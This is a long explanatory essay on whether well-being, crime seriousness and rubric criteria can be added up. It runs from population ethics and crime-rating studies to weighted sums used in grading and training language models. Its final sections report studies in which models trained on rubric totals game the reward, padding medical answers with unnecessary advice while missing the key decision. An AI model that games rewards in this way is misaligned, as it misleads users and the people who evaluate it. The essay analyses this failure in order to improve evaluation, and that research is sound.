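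We could also compare populations by how much well-being they contain, but this assumes that populations contain amounts of well-being, which is close to assuming what we wanted to show. Objects can be more or less beautiful, but it isn't clear that a large enough collection of slightly beautiful objects contains more beauty than one masterpiece. If we instead ask which population is better for its own members, we can't answer by adding up their well-being. When everyone in a small population is better off than everyone in a large one, the small population seems better for its members, however many people the large one has.

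Summing well-being across a population is a problem because well-being is good for someone, and a population isn't a person. Nebel therefore considers living lives in sequence, so that the combined lives belong to a single person. The philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested a similar test in 1946, asking which group's lives one would prefer if one had to live them all, one after another.

But living several people's lives in sequence may be impossible. On some theories of personal identity, a person survives only if someone later is psychologically continuous with them, so nobody could live Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's without any memory of the first. The order of the lives may also matter, because it seems worse to spend one life advancing justice and the next destroying what one achieved than to do great damage first and then repair it. Finally, independence implies that if a life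 is good, living it again is always better, yet someone could be glad of their life without wanting to repeat it, and might prefer a different life that is equally good.

All these proposals also assume that a life has the same value whatever other lives accompany it. But a parent's life may be better because of how their children's lives go, so we can't always combine it with different lives without changing its value.

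Nebel's last proposal combines propositions about people instead of lives. It starts from basic propositions, which are good or bad for someone in the most fundamental way. "You are happy now" might be basic. "You are happy now and there are at least seven giraffes" is not, because only its first half makes it good for you. To combine two propositions, we join them with "and".

Suppose a happy childhood is worth 5 and a sad adulthood is worth −5. Together they may be worth less than 0, because the person's life also went downhill. The philosopher G. E. Moore called this an organic unity, a whole whose value is not the sum of the values of its parts. He thought we could still add if we included the value that comes from the combination. If going downhill is a basic proposition with a value of −2, the value of the whole is 5 − 5 − 2 = −2.

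To combine any two propositions, Nebel lists every basic proposition that follows from them. He then replaces each with an equally good stand-in, chosen so that the stand-ins don't interact to produce new basic propositions. To add up several people's well-being, he finds stand-ins that are as good for a single person as the originals were for each of them. Independence is plausible here because this removes the interactions that caused the earlier violations.

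Adding up well-being in this way requires a very strong assumption about which combinations of goods exist. For any collection of goods belonging to any number of people, there must be one person who could have equally valuable goods that don't affect one another. Suppose the best thing in a life is how its whole story fits together. To add up a thousand such lives, one person would need a thousand separate goods of that importance, but a person has only one life story. In the most extreme version of this view, only complete descriptions of the world are fundamentally good or bad for anyone, and we can't combine them because no two can be true together.

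Nebel leaves open whether sums of well-being exist. Someone who thinks that only the pleasantness of each moment matters can accept the first proposal and add freely, but someone who cares about the shape of a life can't accept it. Whether we can add up well-being therefore depends on what is good for people, which philosophers haven't settled.

### Whether ethics needs a sum

Totalists can accept the axioms for populations, because they think the goodness of a population is additive. Nebel's work on social choice shows how much follows if they are right. Kenneth Arrow said he would have liked to be a utilitarian but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?" Nebel supposes that we have answered this question, so that each person's well-being satisfies the five axioms and we can compare it with other people's.

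 He then adds four conditions on the overall ranking of outcomes:

- If one outcome is better than another for everyone, it is better overall.
- With a fixed population, it doesn't matter which person has which level of well-being.
- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on how the lives in them, and combinations of those lives, compare.
- The overall ranking also satisfies the five axioms.

Nebel proves that only classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, meets all four conditions. The last condition, independence, rules out rival views such as average utilitarianism. A population of one person at level 4 has a higher average than a population of two people at level 3. If we add two people at level 0 to each, the averages become 1.33 and 1.5, which reverses the order and violates independence. Average utilitarians and egalitarians can therefore reject independence,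 even if they accept that individual well-being is additive.

The proof also depends on comparisons between people. If each person has their own ratio scale, with a true zero, but there is no common unit for comparing the scales, then any overall ranking that satisfies the axioms, the first condition and a similar version of the third must copy one person's ranking.

Other defenders rely on Harsanyi. Greaves points out that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects on everyone but never justified adding them rather than combining them some other way. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) says that later utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick also took adding for granted, and that Harsanyi finally gave compelling arguments for it. But his theorem about gambles concerns a fixed group of people, and adding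 a constant to anyone's utilities doesn't change the ranking. So even if Greaves is right that those utilities can count as well-being, the theorem supports adding gains and losses but doesn't supply a zero point for well-being.

Knutsson (2016) doubts that happiness and suffering exist in quantities with enough structure to be added. Suppose Ann suffers while Ben, Chloe and Diana are happy. If we give Ann −2 and the others +1 each, the total is +1, which implies more happiness than suffering. If we give Ann −4 instead, the total is −1. Knutsson thinks that there is no fact about which number is right, and that people who call the balance positive are partly expressing a view about which lives are worth living.

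This is a stronger argument against subtracting suffering from happiness than against adding up suffering alone. Two pains may be comparable in size even if no pain is comparable with a pleasure, and Knutsson accepts that a weaker kind of measurement is enough when everyone suffers. Someone who adds up only harms doesn't need to decide how much good offsets a given harm, but still needs a way of combining harms that satisfies the axioms.

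We can also agree with utilitarians about what to do without adding anything. Suppose we can save either Ann or both Bob and Cat from death. If everyone matters equally, saving Ann alone is exactly as good as saving Bob alone. Saving Bob and Cat is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Cat and worse for nobody. So saving Bob and Cat is better than saving Ann. This reasoning, known as the Argument for Best Outcomes, uses no sum and no zero. In this simple form, it applies only when the people face equal harms. Gustafsson (2021), in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, extends it with a further principle to justify any utilitarian evaluation, though Nebel describes the result as covering only fixed populations.

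Doing without a true zero is harder when the number of people can change. If well-being has only an interval scale, and we require moral rankings to stay the same under every admissible change of scale, we can't say that a life is bad in itself, only that it is better or worse than other lives. Given some modest assumptions, adding people then improves the world exactly when they are better off than the existing average. If everyone alive were in agony, creating more people in slightly less agony would be an improvement. Nebel finds this unacceptable, and concludes that we must either find a ratio scale of well-being or drop the requirement that moral rankings stay the same under every such change.

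## Crime seriousness: a test of whether judged harms add

Crimes are a good test of addition because people can commit several at once. An offender may steal a car and injure its owner, for example. A researcher can ask people to rate the seriousness of the theft, the injury and the two together. If judged seriousness adds, the combined rating should equal the sum of the separate ratings.

### Sellin and Wolfgang's index

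In an ordinary crime count, a murder and a petty theft each count once. In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), Sellin and Wolfgang proposed a total that would reflect seriousness. They asked students, police officers and juvenile court judges to rate 141 offences according to their own views, not what the law or the courts would say. They divided each offence's average rating by the average for stealing one dollar, as in the eight-country comparison, and treated the results as a ratio scale. To score an event, they added the scores of its elements.

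*Prosecutor Perceptions of Crime Seriousness* (Roth, 1978) describes a computer system that showed prosecutors a score based on the index for every case, to help busy offices decide which cases to handle first. At least 91 jurisdictions had installed the system or were installing it.

Adding the scores assumes that their ratios show how many lesser crimes equal a more serious one. In the original study, an assault that killed the victim scored 3.89 times as much as one that put the victim in hospital, so four hospital assaults would outweigh a killing. When Roth had 909 prosecutors rate crimes by a similar method, the ratio was only 2.06, so three would be enough. Theft of $10 scored 4.9 and theft of $10,000 scored 20.4, so five $10 thefts would add more to a city's total than one $10,000 theft. Both groups of raters ranked the crimes sensibly, but that doesn't make these ratios believable.

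### From the rating method to the scale type

Sellin and Wolfgang based their ratio scale on how they had collected the ratings. According to Normandeau, who repeated part of the study in Montreal, they preferred magnitude estimation to category ratings because the numbers come from the rater, not the experimenter. Since raters could choose any numbers, it seemed natural to treat the ratios between them as ratios of seriousness.

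Pease and colleagues call this evidence indirect. They cite a 1966 review by Rose, who was surprised that additivity was "assumed and not empirically tested". Wolfgang himself later conceded that the ratio-scale assumption was the most controversial part of the work. Pease and colleagues also mention a finding that people substantially revise their seriousness judgments when asked, and they consider this inconsistent with additivity. That point is weaker, because people can revise their judgments of the parts and the whole together.

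Even a ratio scale doesn't guarantee that combinations add. Temperature in kelvins has a true zero, but pouring together two cups of water at 300 kelvins gives water at 300 kelvins, not 600, because temperatures average even though the heat in the cups adds. Likewise, showing that one crime can be twice as serious as another wouldn't show whether the seriousness of two crimes adds or averages.

### The same offence twice

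In 1974, Pease, Ireson and Thorpe tested additivity by examining whether people thought committing the same offence twice in a short time was twice as serious as committing it once. Only 32% did.

Pease and colleagues conclude that people don't judge a complex crime by mentally adding up its parts. They also say that no one should predict its seriousness from the scores of its parts, though people may still be able to judge the whole crime directly and consistently.

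The result is strong evidence for the conclusion about individuals. If anything, 32% may be too high, because "twice" is the obvious answer to a question about doing something twice, and some people may have given it without considering seriousness. The result is weaker evidence against the index, which uses averages. If a third of people say "twice", a third say "one and a half times" and a third say "two and a half times", the average is double. We can reject addition for averages only if we know that individual departures from double don't cancel out.

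### Money taken in a theft, a robbery and a killing

Stephen Gottfredson, Kathy Young and William Laufer examined how the amount of money taken affects the seriousness of different crimes. If judged harms add, a given loss should contribute the same number of points whatever else the offender did. *Describing Probation Populations* (Gottfredson, 1981) summarises their results and calls the additive assumption "untenable". A loss added less to the seriousness of a robbery than to that of a theft, and if the event included a rape or a death, the amount of money made no difference.

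The relationship between loss and seriousness followed the equation

log(seriousness) = b + a × log(loss in dollars),

where b sets the general level for each type of crime and a determines how fast seriousness rises with the loss. The value of a was 0.1129 for theft, 0.0863 for burglary and 0.0472 for robbery.

The smaller values of a don't refute addition by themselves. Adding 20 points raises a score of 80 by a quarter and a score of 40 by half, so a would be smaller for the more serious crime even if the harms added perfectly. To test addition, we have to compare the number of points the money adds to each crime. It does add fewer when the rest of the crime is worse. On Gottfredson's equations, raising the loss from $10 to $1,000 adds about 27 points to a theft from a private place, 22 to a burglary of a private place, and 13 or 19 to a robbery, depending on which of his two robbery equations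 applies.

The result for killings could be a more serious problem for addition. If a larger loss makes a theft worse but doesn't make a killing any more serious, no order-preserving change to the numbers can make the parts add. However, a small effect is hard to distinguish from no effect. In the American scores that Normandeau compiled, a theft of $5,000 scored 4 and an assault causing death scored 26. Addition predicts 30 for the two together, and a rater who thinks in round numbers may ignore the difference between 26 and 30.

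### A bad cheque and a rape

Gottfredson then tried to build a better scale. *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness* (Gottfredson, 1981) reports that 1,024 undergraduates largely agreed about how serious crimes were. The scale ran from 1 to 100, with the impulsive killing of a stranger at the top. The ratings of 162 offences fell into about six groups: vice, bodily harm, property loss, offences against social order, fraud and major drug crimes. Two offences could have similar scores for different reasons. Groping a woman and running away scored about 40, and so did using false identification to get goods from a shop.

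These groups don't prove that seriousness lacks a common unit. They reflect how ratings vary together across people. For example, someone who judges one vice severely tends to judge other vices severely. People's spending on food and on travel also varies separately, even though both are measured in money.

The offence descriptions in this study didn't mention how much money was involved. When Gottfredson combined the new scores with the earlier equations for monetary loss, a cheque fraud of about $150 scored as more serious than a rape.

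Gottfredson traced the absurdity to losses the raters had already assumed. Someone who rates "writing worthless cheques" has to imagine some loss, so the score already includes one. Working backwards, he estimated that his raters had been thinking of $850 to $900 for a series of cheque frauds, about $150 for a simple theft, $50 for a street robbery and nothing for a rape. He notes that these figures are close to the real average losses.

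Cheque fraud, for which a was 0.1335, shows the size of the error. If we treat the score as the value for a loss of one dollar, a loss of $150 multiplies it by 150^0.1335 = 1.95. If the score already assumes a loss of $875, we should multiply it by (150/875)^0.1335 = 0.79 instead, because the fraud is smaller than the one the raters had in mind.

The same double counting can occur whenever someone adds scores for parts that people rated separately. A rater who hears "robbery" may imagine an injury, and adding points for an injury then counts it twice. Gottfredson found that people inferred physical harm even from descriptions that carefully left it out. So an additive index can fail because the parts overlap in the raters' minds, even if the harms themselves add.

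His own scoring system does not add scores into a total. It scores each case separately on every dimension that applies and counts only the most serious harm to each victim. This avoids double counting, but it leaves no overall figure for comparing a large fraud with a minor assault. To compare probation caseloads in three states, he used each case's highest score, which amounts to assuming that lesser offences add nothing.

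### Bundles of violent acts

In *Bundling violence*, Osman, Mareschal and Hannon (2021) asked members of the public to read descriptions of two violent prison outbreaks and choose the more violent one, instead of rating each. One outbreak might involve 2 minor and 8 severe acts, and the other 7 minor and 4 severe acts. There are at least three ways to compare them.

| Method | 2 minor, 8 severe | 7 minor, 4 severe |
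|---|---|---|
| Count every act | 10 | 11 |
| Count only severe acts | 8 | 4 |
| Count each severe act as 5 minor ones | 42 | 27 |

Across four experiments, 60% of participants chose by severity in at least three of their four choices, and 16% chose by the plain count in at least three. Many official tools for assessing violence use the plain count, so Osman and colleagues warn that the public may misunderstand the totals.

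Most people evidently care about severity, but their choices don't show that they add harms together. The first outbreak has the larger weighted sum whenever a severe act counts for more than 1.25 minor ones, but people who ignored minor acts entirely would choose it too. A better test would compare 10 minor and 4 severe acts with 1 minor and 5 severe acts. Someone who counts only severe acts would choose the second outbreak, while someone who adds and counts each severe act as five minor ones would choose the first, because its total is 30 and the second's is 26.

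In another task, participants had to fill in a missing number to make one outbreak more or less violent than another. Only about half of the answers followed the instructions, and some people just copied the number from the other outbreak. This suggests that many people find it hard to combine numbers and severity, so their judgments may fail to add partly because they had trouble doing the task.

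### Averaging models of moral judgment

The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people combine information by averaging it. Averaging and adding predict opposite effects when a minor wrong accompanies a major one. Suppose people rate poisoning a dog 8 for wrongness and pocketing a waitress's tip 5. If they add, they would judge doing both worse than poisoning the dog alone, but if they average, they would rate the pair only 6.5.

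Hommers and Anderson report that several studies supported an averaging rule for punishment, in which people combine two aspects of one act, the agent's intent and the damage done. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, tested how people combine separate acts. One hundred students rated 25 pairs of bad deeds for overall wrongness on a nine-point scale. The deeds ranged from keeping a dime found in a telephone booth to poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barked.

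If people simply added the seriousness of two deeds, or averaged it with fixed weights, replacing one deed with a worse one would change the rating by the same amount whatever the other deed was. For 85 of the 100 students, the change depended on the other deed. The second deed mattered less when the first was very bad, just as the money mattered less in a robbery. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 38 other students.

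Birnbaum's explanation was that the worse deed pulls the judgment towards itself. In a simple version of this idea, each deed starts with half the weight, and some weight then moves from the milder deed to the worse one. If 0.2 moves, deeds rated 8 and 4 give a pair rating of

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8,

instead of the plain average of 6. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, reports that later work on judging people by their deeds also found extra weight on the worst one.

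The departures from the simple models were systematic but not large. Predictions from a weighted sum of the single ratings correlated at 0.94 with the actual pair ratings in one experiment and 0.95 in the other, which Birnbaum considered good enough for practical prediction. A weighted sum can therefore predict how people will rate two deeds together even if it doesn't correctly describe how they judge them. The fit also can't show that people add rather than average, because every set contained exactly two deeds, and the two models fit equally well when the number of deeds is fixed. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary that number, for example by presenting each deed alone as well as in pairs.

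### Why judgments might fail to add

Raters might add perfectly but report the result on a distorted scale. Suppose someone thinks two thefts are twice as serious as one, but reports the square root of the seriousness they feel. They will say that two thefts are 1.41 times as serious as one. Birnbaum's argument that people report differences even when asked for ratios raises the same worry about the 32% result. A nine-point scale also limits the total, since two deeds rated 8 and 5 separately can't be rated 13 together.

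Birnbaum tested this possibility by removing every pair that contained either of the two worst deeds, whose ratings might have bunched up at the end of the scale. The pattern remained. It also remained when he relabelled the top category "extremely evil". For pairs of about equally bad deeds, the ratings rose in a nearly straight line with the ratings of the single deeds, so there was little sign of a distorted scale.

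Asking raters to compare differences is a more direct check. If people add, swapping a found dime for a stolen tip should make the same difference whether the person has also poisoned a dog or played poker on a Sunday. If raters consistently say the swap makes a larger difference in the poker case, stretching the rating scale can't explain it, because the order of the differences already contradicts addition.

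Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, ran a similar test on how much people like someone described by two adjectives. Changing the spacing of the ratings removed most of the non-additive pattern, so the ratings alone couldn't show whether the impressions add. But when people judged the differences between pairs, even the order of their answers was inconsistent with addition. This is strong evidence about likeableness, and it also makes a distorted scale a less plausible explanation for the moral ratings. A similar test with crimes would give stronger evidence about those ratings.

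Mistakes and insensitivity to number are harder to rule out. Someone may read "two assaults" as "assault", much as the prison participants copied a number without working out its effect. Researchers could show one, two and four offences side by side, repeat the questions on another day and let people correct their answers. If the departures from addition came from inattention, they should shrink. If people still judged four assaults to be less than four times as serious as one, their judgment would look more like a considered view.

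The harm of two wrongs might reasonably differ from the sum of their separate harms, because wrongs can interact. A second burglary in the same week may leave a victim afraid to stay at home, so that the two together do more than twice the harm of one. Stealing a wallet may add less harm when the victim is also killed, since a dead person can't use it. Researchers could test for interaction by comparing how people rate two assaults by one person on the same victim with how they rate two assaults by different people on strangers in different cities, which have little opportunity to affect each other. Interaction is a good explanation if the ratings add only for the second pair, but it isn't enough if they add for neither.

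### From judged seriousness to harm

Even if all these tests showed that people's judgments of harm don't add, the harms themselves might. Two identical engines produce twice the sound energy of one but don't sound twice as loud, so a listener's report is a poor guide to whether the energy adds. A rater's report may be an equally poor guide to whether harms add.

Seriousness also isn't the same as harm. Several of Roth's prosecutors said that whether an assault victim dies is largely chance, and that a thief takes whatever happens to be in the room. They therefore gave the injury or the amount less weight than the fact that an assault or theft had taken place. Their ratings were partly about the offender's conduct. Similarly, someone who averages two bad deeds may be judging what kind of person would do them. An average is a sensible way to describe a person's typical behaviour, but not the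 total harm an attacker did to two victims.

Conversely, if everyone had rated two offences as twice as serious as one, this would not have proved that harms add, because people might just have been multiplying by two. Harms add only if some way of combining them satisfies the axioms of addition. Ratings of crimes can't establish that, though they can reveal interactions between harms that any additive account has to explain.

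The problem is worse for an index meant to represent public opinion, because such an index is supposed to measure the judgments themselves. If people think that a robbery with a large loss is only slightly worse than one with a small loss, totals that differ greatly misrepresent their opinion.

Some newer indices base their weights on sentencing instead of public ratings. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index takes its weights from sentencing guidelines, and Britain's official statistics agency drew on it and other earlier measures when developing its own Crime Severity Score (ONS, 2016). If weights are proportional to sentences, ten crimes that each carry one year in prison count as much as one crime that carries ten. Years in prison do add, since a prisoner can serve one after another, but this doesn't establish that the ten crimes together did as much harm as the one.

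## Weighted sums across criteria: rubrics and combined rewards

Suppose a grader scores two answers from 0 to 5 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Answer X gets 5 and 2, and answer Y gets 3 and 3. X has the higher total, 7 to 6. If the harmlessness scale had run from 0 to 15 instead, tripling every harmlessness score, X would have 5 + 6 = 11 and Y would have 3 + 9 = 12, so Y would have the higher total.

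Adding two criteria raises the same problem as adding two raters' scores. X is ahead by 2 points on helpfulness and Y is ahead by 1 point on harmlessness. If a helpfulness point has weight h and a harmlessness point has weight s, X wins when

2h > s.

As with two raters, the zero points of the two scales don't matter. But if nothing connects the scales' units, the result depends entirely on the weights.

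### What an additive score requires

Multi-attribute value theory is the part of decision theory that deals with options that are better in some ways and worse in others. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, credits Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa with the first complete account of how to analyse such decisions, in 1976. An additive score for answer a has the form

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a),

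where vᵢ(a) is the answer's score on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion.

This formula can represent someone's preferences only if they satisfy mutual preferential independence. This means that when two answers have the same scores on any set of criteria, which answer is better must not depend on what those shared scores are. Suppose the criteria are accuracy, detail and brevity. We may prefer a long, detailed answer to a short, sketchy one when both are accurate, but prefer the short one when both are wrong because it misleads people less. The trade-off between detail and brevity then depends on accuracy, and no weights can represent it.

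With three or more criteria, mutual preferential independence is enough for an additive score to exist, provided that each criterion matters and has enough levels. With only two, the ranking must also satisfy double cancellation, as in the earlier example of harm and intent.

Each criterion also needs an interval scale. The manual tells analysts who score options directly to check that a 20-point difference represents exactly half as much improvement as a 40-point difference.

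Finally, the weights have to be trade-off rates between stated ranges. In the manual's procedure, an analyst gives 0 to a specified poor level of performance and 100 to a specified good one. The weight of a criterion is the value of moving from 0 to 100 on it, compared with the same move on the other criteria. If 0 on harmlessness means giving instructions for a poison, someone may consider the move to a harmless answer ten times as valuable as the move from a useless answer to an excellent one. If 0 means making a rude remark, the same person may consider the move to a harmless answer only a tenth as valuable as the move from useless to excellent, even though their values haven't changed.

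The statement "Harmlessness is more important than helpfulness" therefore doesn't determine a weight. People who assign weights for "importance" without seeing the ranges have to imagine them. The manual advises officials who don't plan a full analysis to avoid 0-to-100 scores, because such scores give "the intuitive but incorrect message that the scores can then be added together".

### How normalisation changes the weights

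Analysts often rescale the criteria before adding them, so that no criterion dominates just because it has larger numbers. Min–max normalisation turns the lowest score on each criterion into 0 and the highest into 1. Dividing by the range of the scores sets the weights, even though the method looks neutral. Here is what happens to X and Y when we normalise both criteria, add them, and vary which other answer is in the comparison.

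| Third answer (helpfulness, harmlessness) | X's total | Y's total | Third answer's total | Helpfulness points that one harmlessness point is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| 4, 0 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 5 |

The third answer comes last both times, but X wins in one case and Y in the other. Dias, Silva and Alçada-Almeida call this a rank reversal in *Multi-criteria Environmental Performance Assessment with an Additive Model*. They note that in a weighted sum it can happen only when the added or removed option has the highest or lowest score on some criterion. Some analysts consider rank reversals a flaw, while others think comparison with a third option is relevant. The second view is hard to believe here, since the existence of a useless answer is not evidence about how much harmlessness matters.

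Analysts can avoid the reversal by changing the weights whenever the range changes, or by fixing the range in advance. Converting scores to z-scores, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, doesn't avoid it. If a group of chatbots has a standard deviation of 1 point in helpfulness and 0.1 points in harmlessness, then after conversion one harmlessness point counts as much as ten helpfulness points, and trivial differences in harmlessness can determine the ranking.

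A judge's errors also change how much each criterion affects the total. Fan, Wu and colleagues studied LLM judges that check answers against a list of criteria in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). They define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that really meet it, minus the average for answers that don't. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the answers that meet an accuracy criterion and 5% of those that don't, but for a tone criterion it passes 60% and 40%. The gains are 0.9 and 0.2, so even with equal weights, meeting the accuracy criterion raises the expected total 4.5 times as much as meeting the tone criterion.

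Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain mostly made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the correct labels. With one judge's unrounded scores, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly by the totals fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors. In the example, it would multiply the errors about tone by five. The experiment also defines a correct ranking as one that places answers meeting more criteria higher, which is appropriate only if all the criteria matter equally.

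### What one point means in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models handle 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. The negative criteria describe faults, such as a harmful suggestion. An LLM judge decides whether each criterion applies, and the score is

total points / sum of the positive points available.

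An answer with more faults than merits gets a negative score. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure averages all the conversation scores and then restricts the average to the range from 0 to 1. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead describes restricting each answer's score. The difference matters for safety because the second method counts a very harmful answer as no worse than a useless one. If a model scores 0.8 in one conversation and −0.6 in another, its average is 0.1 with the first method and 0.4 with the second.

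A point has a fairly clear meaning within one conversation. A fault worth −5 exactly cancels a merit worth +5, and a physician could say whether that seems right. But the value of a point changes from one conversation to another. A fault worth −10 lowers the score by 0.5 if the rubric has 20 positive points and by 0.1 if it has 100. A physician who adds positive criteria to a rubric therefore also reduces the effect of its penalties, perhaps without intending to.

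The choice of denominator can change which model scores higher. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for avoiding faults and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the points. This always ranks answers to a single prompt in the same order as HealthBench's formula, but it may rank models differently across prompts. In the example below, neither model commits any faults.

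| | Prompt 1 (20 positive points, no penalties) | Prompt 2 (10 positive points, 30 penalty points) | Mean with HealthBench's formula | Mean with Mahmoud and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | earns 16 | earns 4 | 0.60 | 0.825 |
| Model Q | earns 12 | earns 8 | 0.70 | 0.775 |

Both formulas are reasonable, but a positive point on the second prompt is worth 1/10 with HealthBench's formula and 1/40 with the other.

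### Pass/fail criteria and their weights

Some developers use only pass/fail criteria. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIFESEARCH*, describe a benchmark of 203 research tasks from everyday life and work, with 4,014 criteria. Annotators gave each criterion a weight from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, for its relative importance to the user's request. If y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score for a task is

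Σ(w × y) / Σw,

and the benchmark score is the plain average over tasks.

Pass/fail criteria avoid the ordinal problem in one respect, because each has only one step, from fail to pass, and there are no other steps within the criterion to compare it with. The range is also clear, so a weight could be a proper trade-off rate if annotators thought of it as the value of turning a fail into a pass.

But the weights are now ratings themselves. Suppose one answer meets a criterion with weight 0.9, and another meets two criteria with weight 0.5 each. The second answer wins, 1.0 to 0.9. If the annotator had used 0.4 instead of 0.5, the weights would keep the same order, but the first answer would win, 0.9 to 0.8. The formula therefore requires weights on a ratio scale, and the value of meeting two criteria must equal the sum of their separate values. An annotator who rates importance in steps of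 0.1 hasn't said that two criteria at 0.5 outweigh one at 0.9.

The annotators also marked each criterion as "must have" or "nice to have", but the formula uses only the numerical weights. An answer can therefore miss a "must have" criterion and make up for it in the score by meeting "nice to have" ones.

The benchmark's ranking of AI systems agreed closely with a human ranking (rank correlation 0.89), which supports using the scores to order systems. But the correlation doesn't establish that the top system, GPT-5.6 Sol, is 63.4% of the way to a perfect report in any sense beyond having scored 63.4%.

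Rubrics with graded criteria also have the original problem that the steps between levels may not be equal. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that lets designers give each level of an ordinal criterion a value from 0 to 1. A designer who gives five levels the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 has assumed that the steps are equal, though others can at least challenge the values because they are written down.

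### Criteria that overlap

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers chose the weights for these labels by hand, setting them at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

One rubric in their medical dataset concerns a man with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends giving only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose one imaginary answer works out the full dose and recommends giving all of it, while another recommends 150 units and explains why, without any calculation.

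| Criterion | Points in the rubric | Weight by label | Full dose | Partial dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 5 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why to give only part of the dose | 4 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | 0.7 | arguable | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0.7 | yes | no |
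| Interprets the blood test | 2 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Overlooks the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | 0.9 for avoiding it | yes | no |

With the rubric's points, the partial dose gets 9. The full dose also gets 9, or 12 if the judge gives credit for the calculation steps. With the weights by label, the partial dose gets 2.6 and the full dose gets 2.0 or 2.7. So the full dose, which is the risky answer, can score higher under either set of weights. The rubric gives points for the same arithmetic under two headings, as Gottfredson's crime scores counted the same loss twice.

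Despite such cases, the weights had little effect in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. On part of HealthBench, a model trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them. We would expect this if good answers usually meet most criteria of every kind, because then almost any positive weights give a similar ranking. The weights matter when an answer is good on some criteria and bad on others, as in the table.

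The best results overall came from giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then give a low rating to a response that calculates correctly but makes a risky recommendation. But nobody can inspect how the judge weighs the criteria against each other, and the rating has all the problems of a single moral rating.

### Criteria that depend on one another

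Training a model on a total makes any fault in that total more serious, because it pushes the model towards whatever earns points most easily. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on a weighted sum of medical criteria. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria from physicians, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. In reply to a parent whose baby had a fever, the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Two LLM judges that saw no rubric also chose the untrained model's medical answers over the trained model's, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

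According to the paper, the problem is that points are added across criteria, so a model that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points with unnecessary advice. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but sorted the criteria into groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all the criteria in it. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, and the HealthBench score rose slightly too. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped (27.1), and changing the weights didn't help (25.3).

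This violates preferential independence. Extra advice may improve an answer that begins by telling the parent to call a doctor, but worsen one where that instruction is missing or hard to find. The researchers tried only one alternative set of weights, though, and a large enough weight on the main decision would stop other criteria from making up for a failure there. Addition also can't be the whole explanation, because grouping recovered only about a third of the loss, and training on a weighted sum improved the corresponding score by 16 points in creative and practical writing.

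Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal and attributed it to missing criteria. Their trained models improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that check whether an answer mentions something, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. The two explanations are compatible. If no criterion penalises burying the main point, neither changing the weights nor grouping the criteria will fully prevent it.

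Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, keep the sum but adjust its terms. They use an LLM to identify which criteria depend on others. For instance, credit for using evidence should depend on whether the facts are right. If the judge gives a probability p that an answer meets a criterion, and a probability q that it meets the prerequisite, the adjusted value is

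p × (q + (1 − q) × λ),

where λ is the share of the credit that remains when the prerequisite fails. For a strong prerequisite they set λ at 0.2. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the adjusted value is 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.40, so a criterion worth 8 points adds 3.2 instead of 7.2.

On 500 HealthBench conversations, a model trained this way scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum. Removing all credit whenever a prerequisite failed did worse than either, at 54.6. One likely reason is that when a judge wrongly marks even one prerequisite as failed, the answer loses credit it deserved. However, the values of λ are new weights, which the researchers chose by hand.

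### Adding reward models

Instead of using a rubric, a developer may train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then add their scores. If both follow the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores reflects how much annotators agree on which is better, so adding the scores weights each criterion by that agreement rather than by how much is at stake. If the annotators who judged harmlessness were more consistent, their reward model would have larger score differences, and harmlessness would get more weight although no one chose this.

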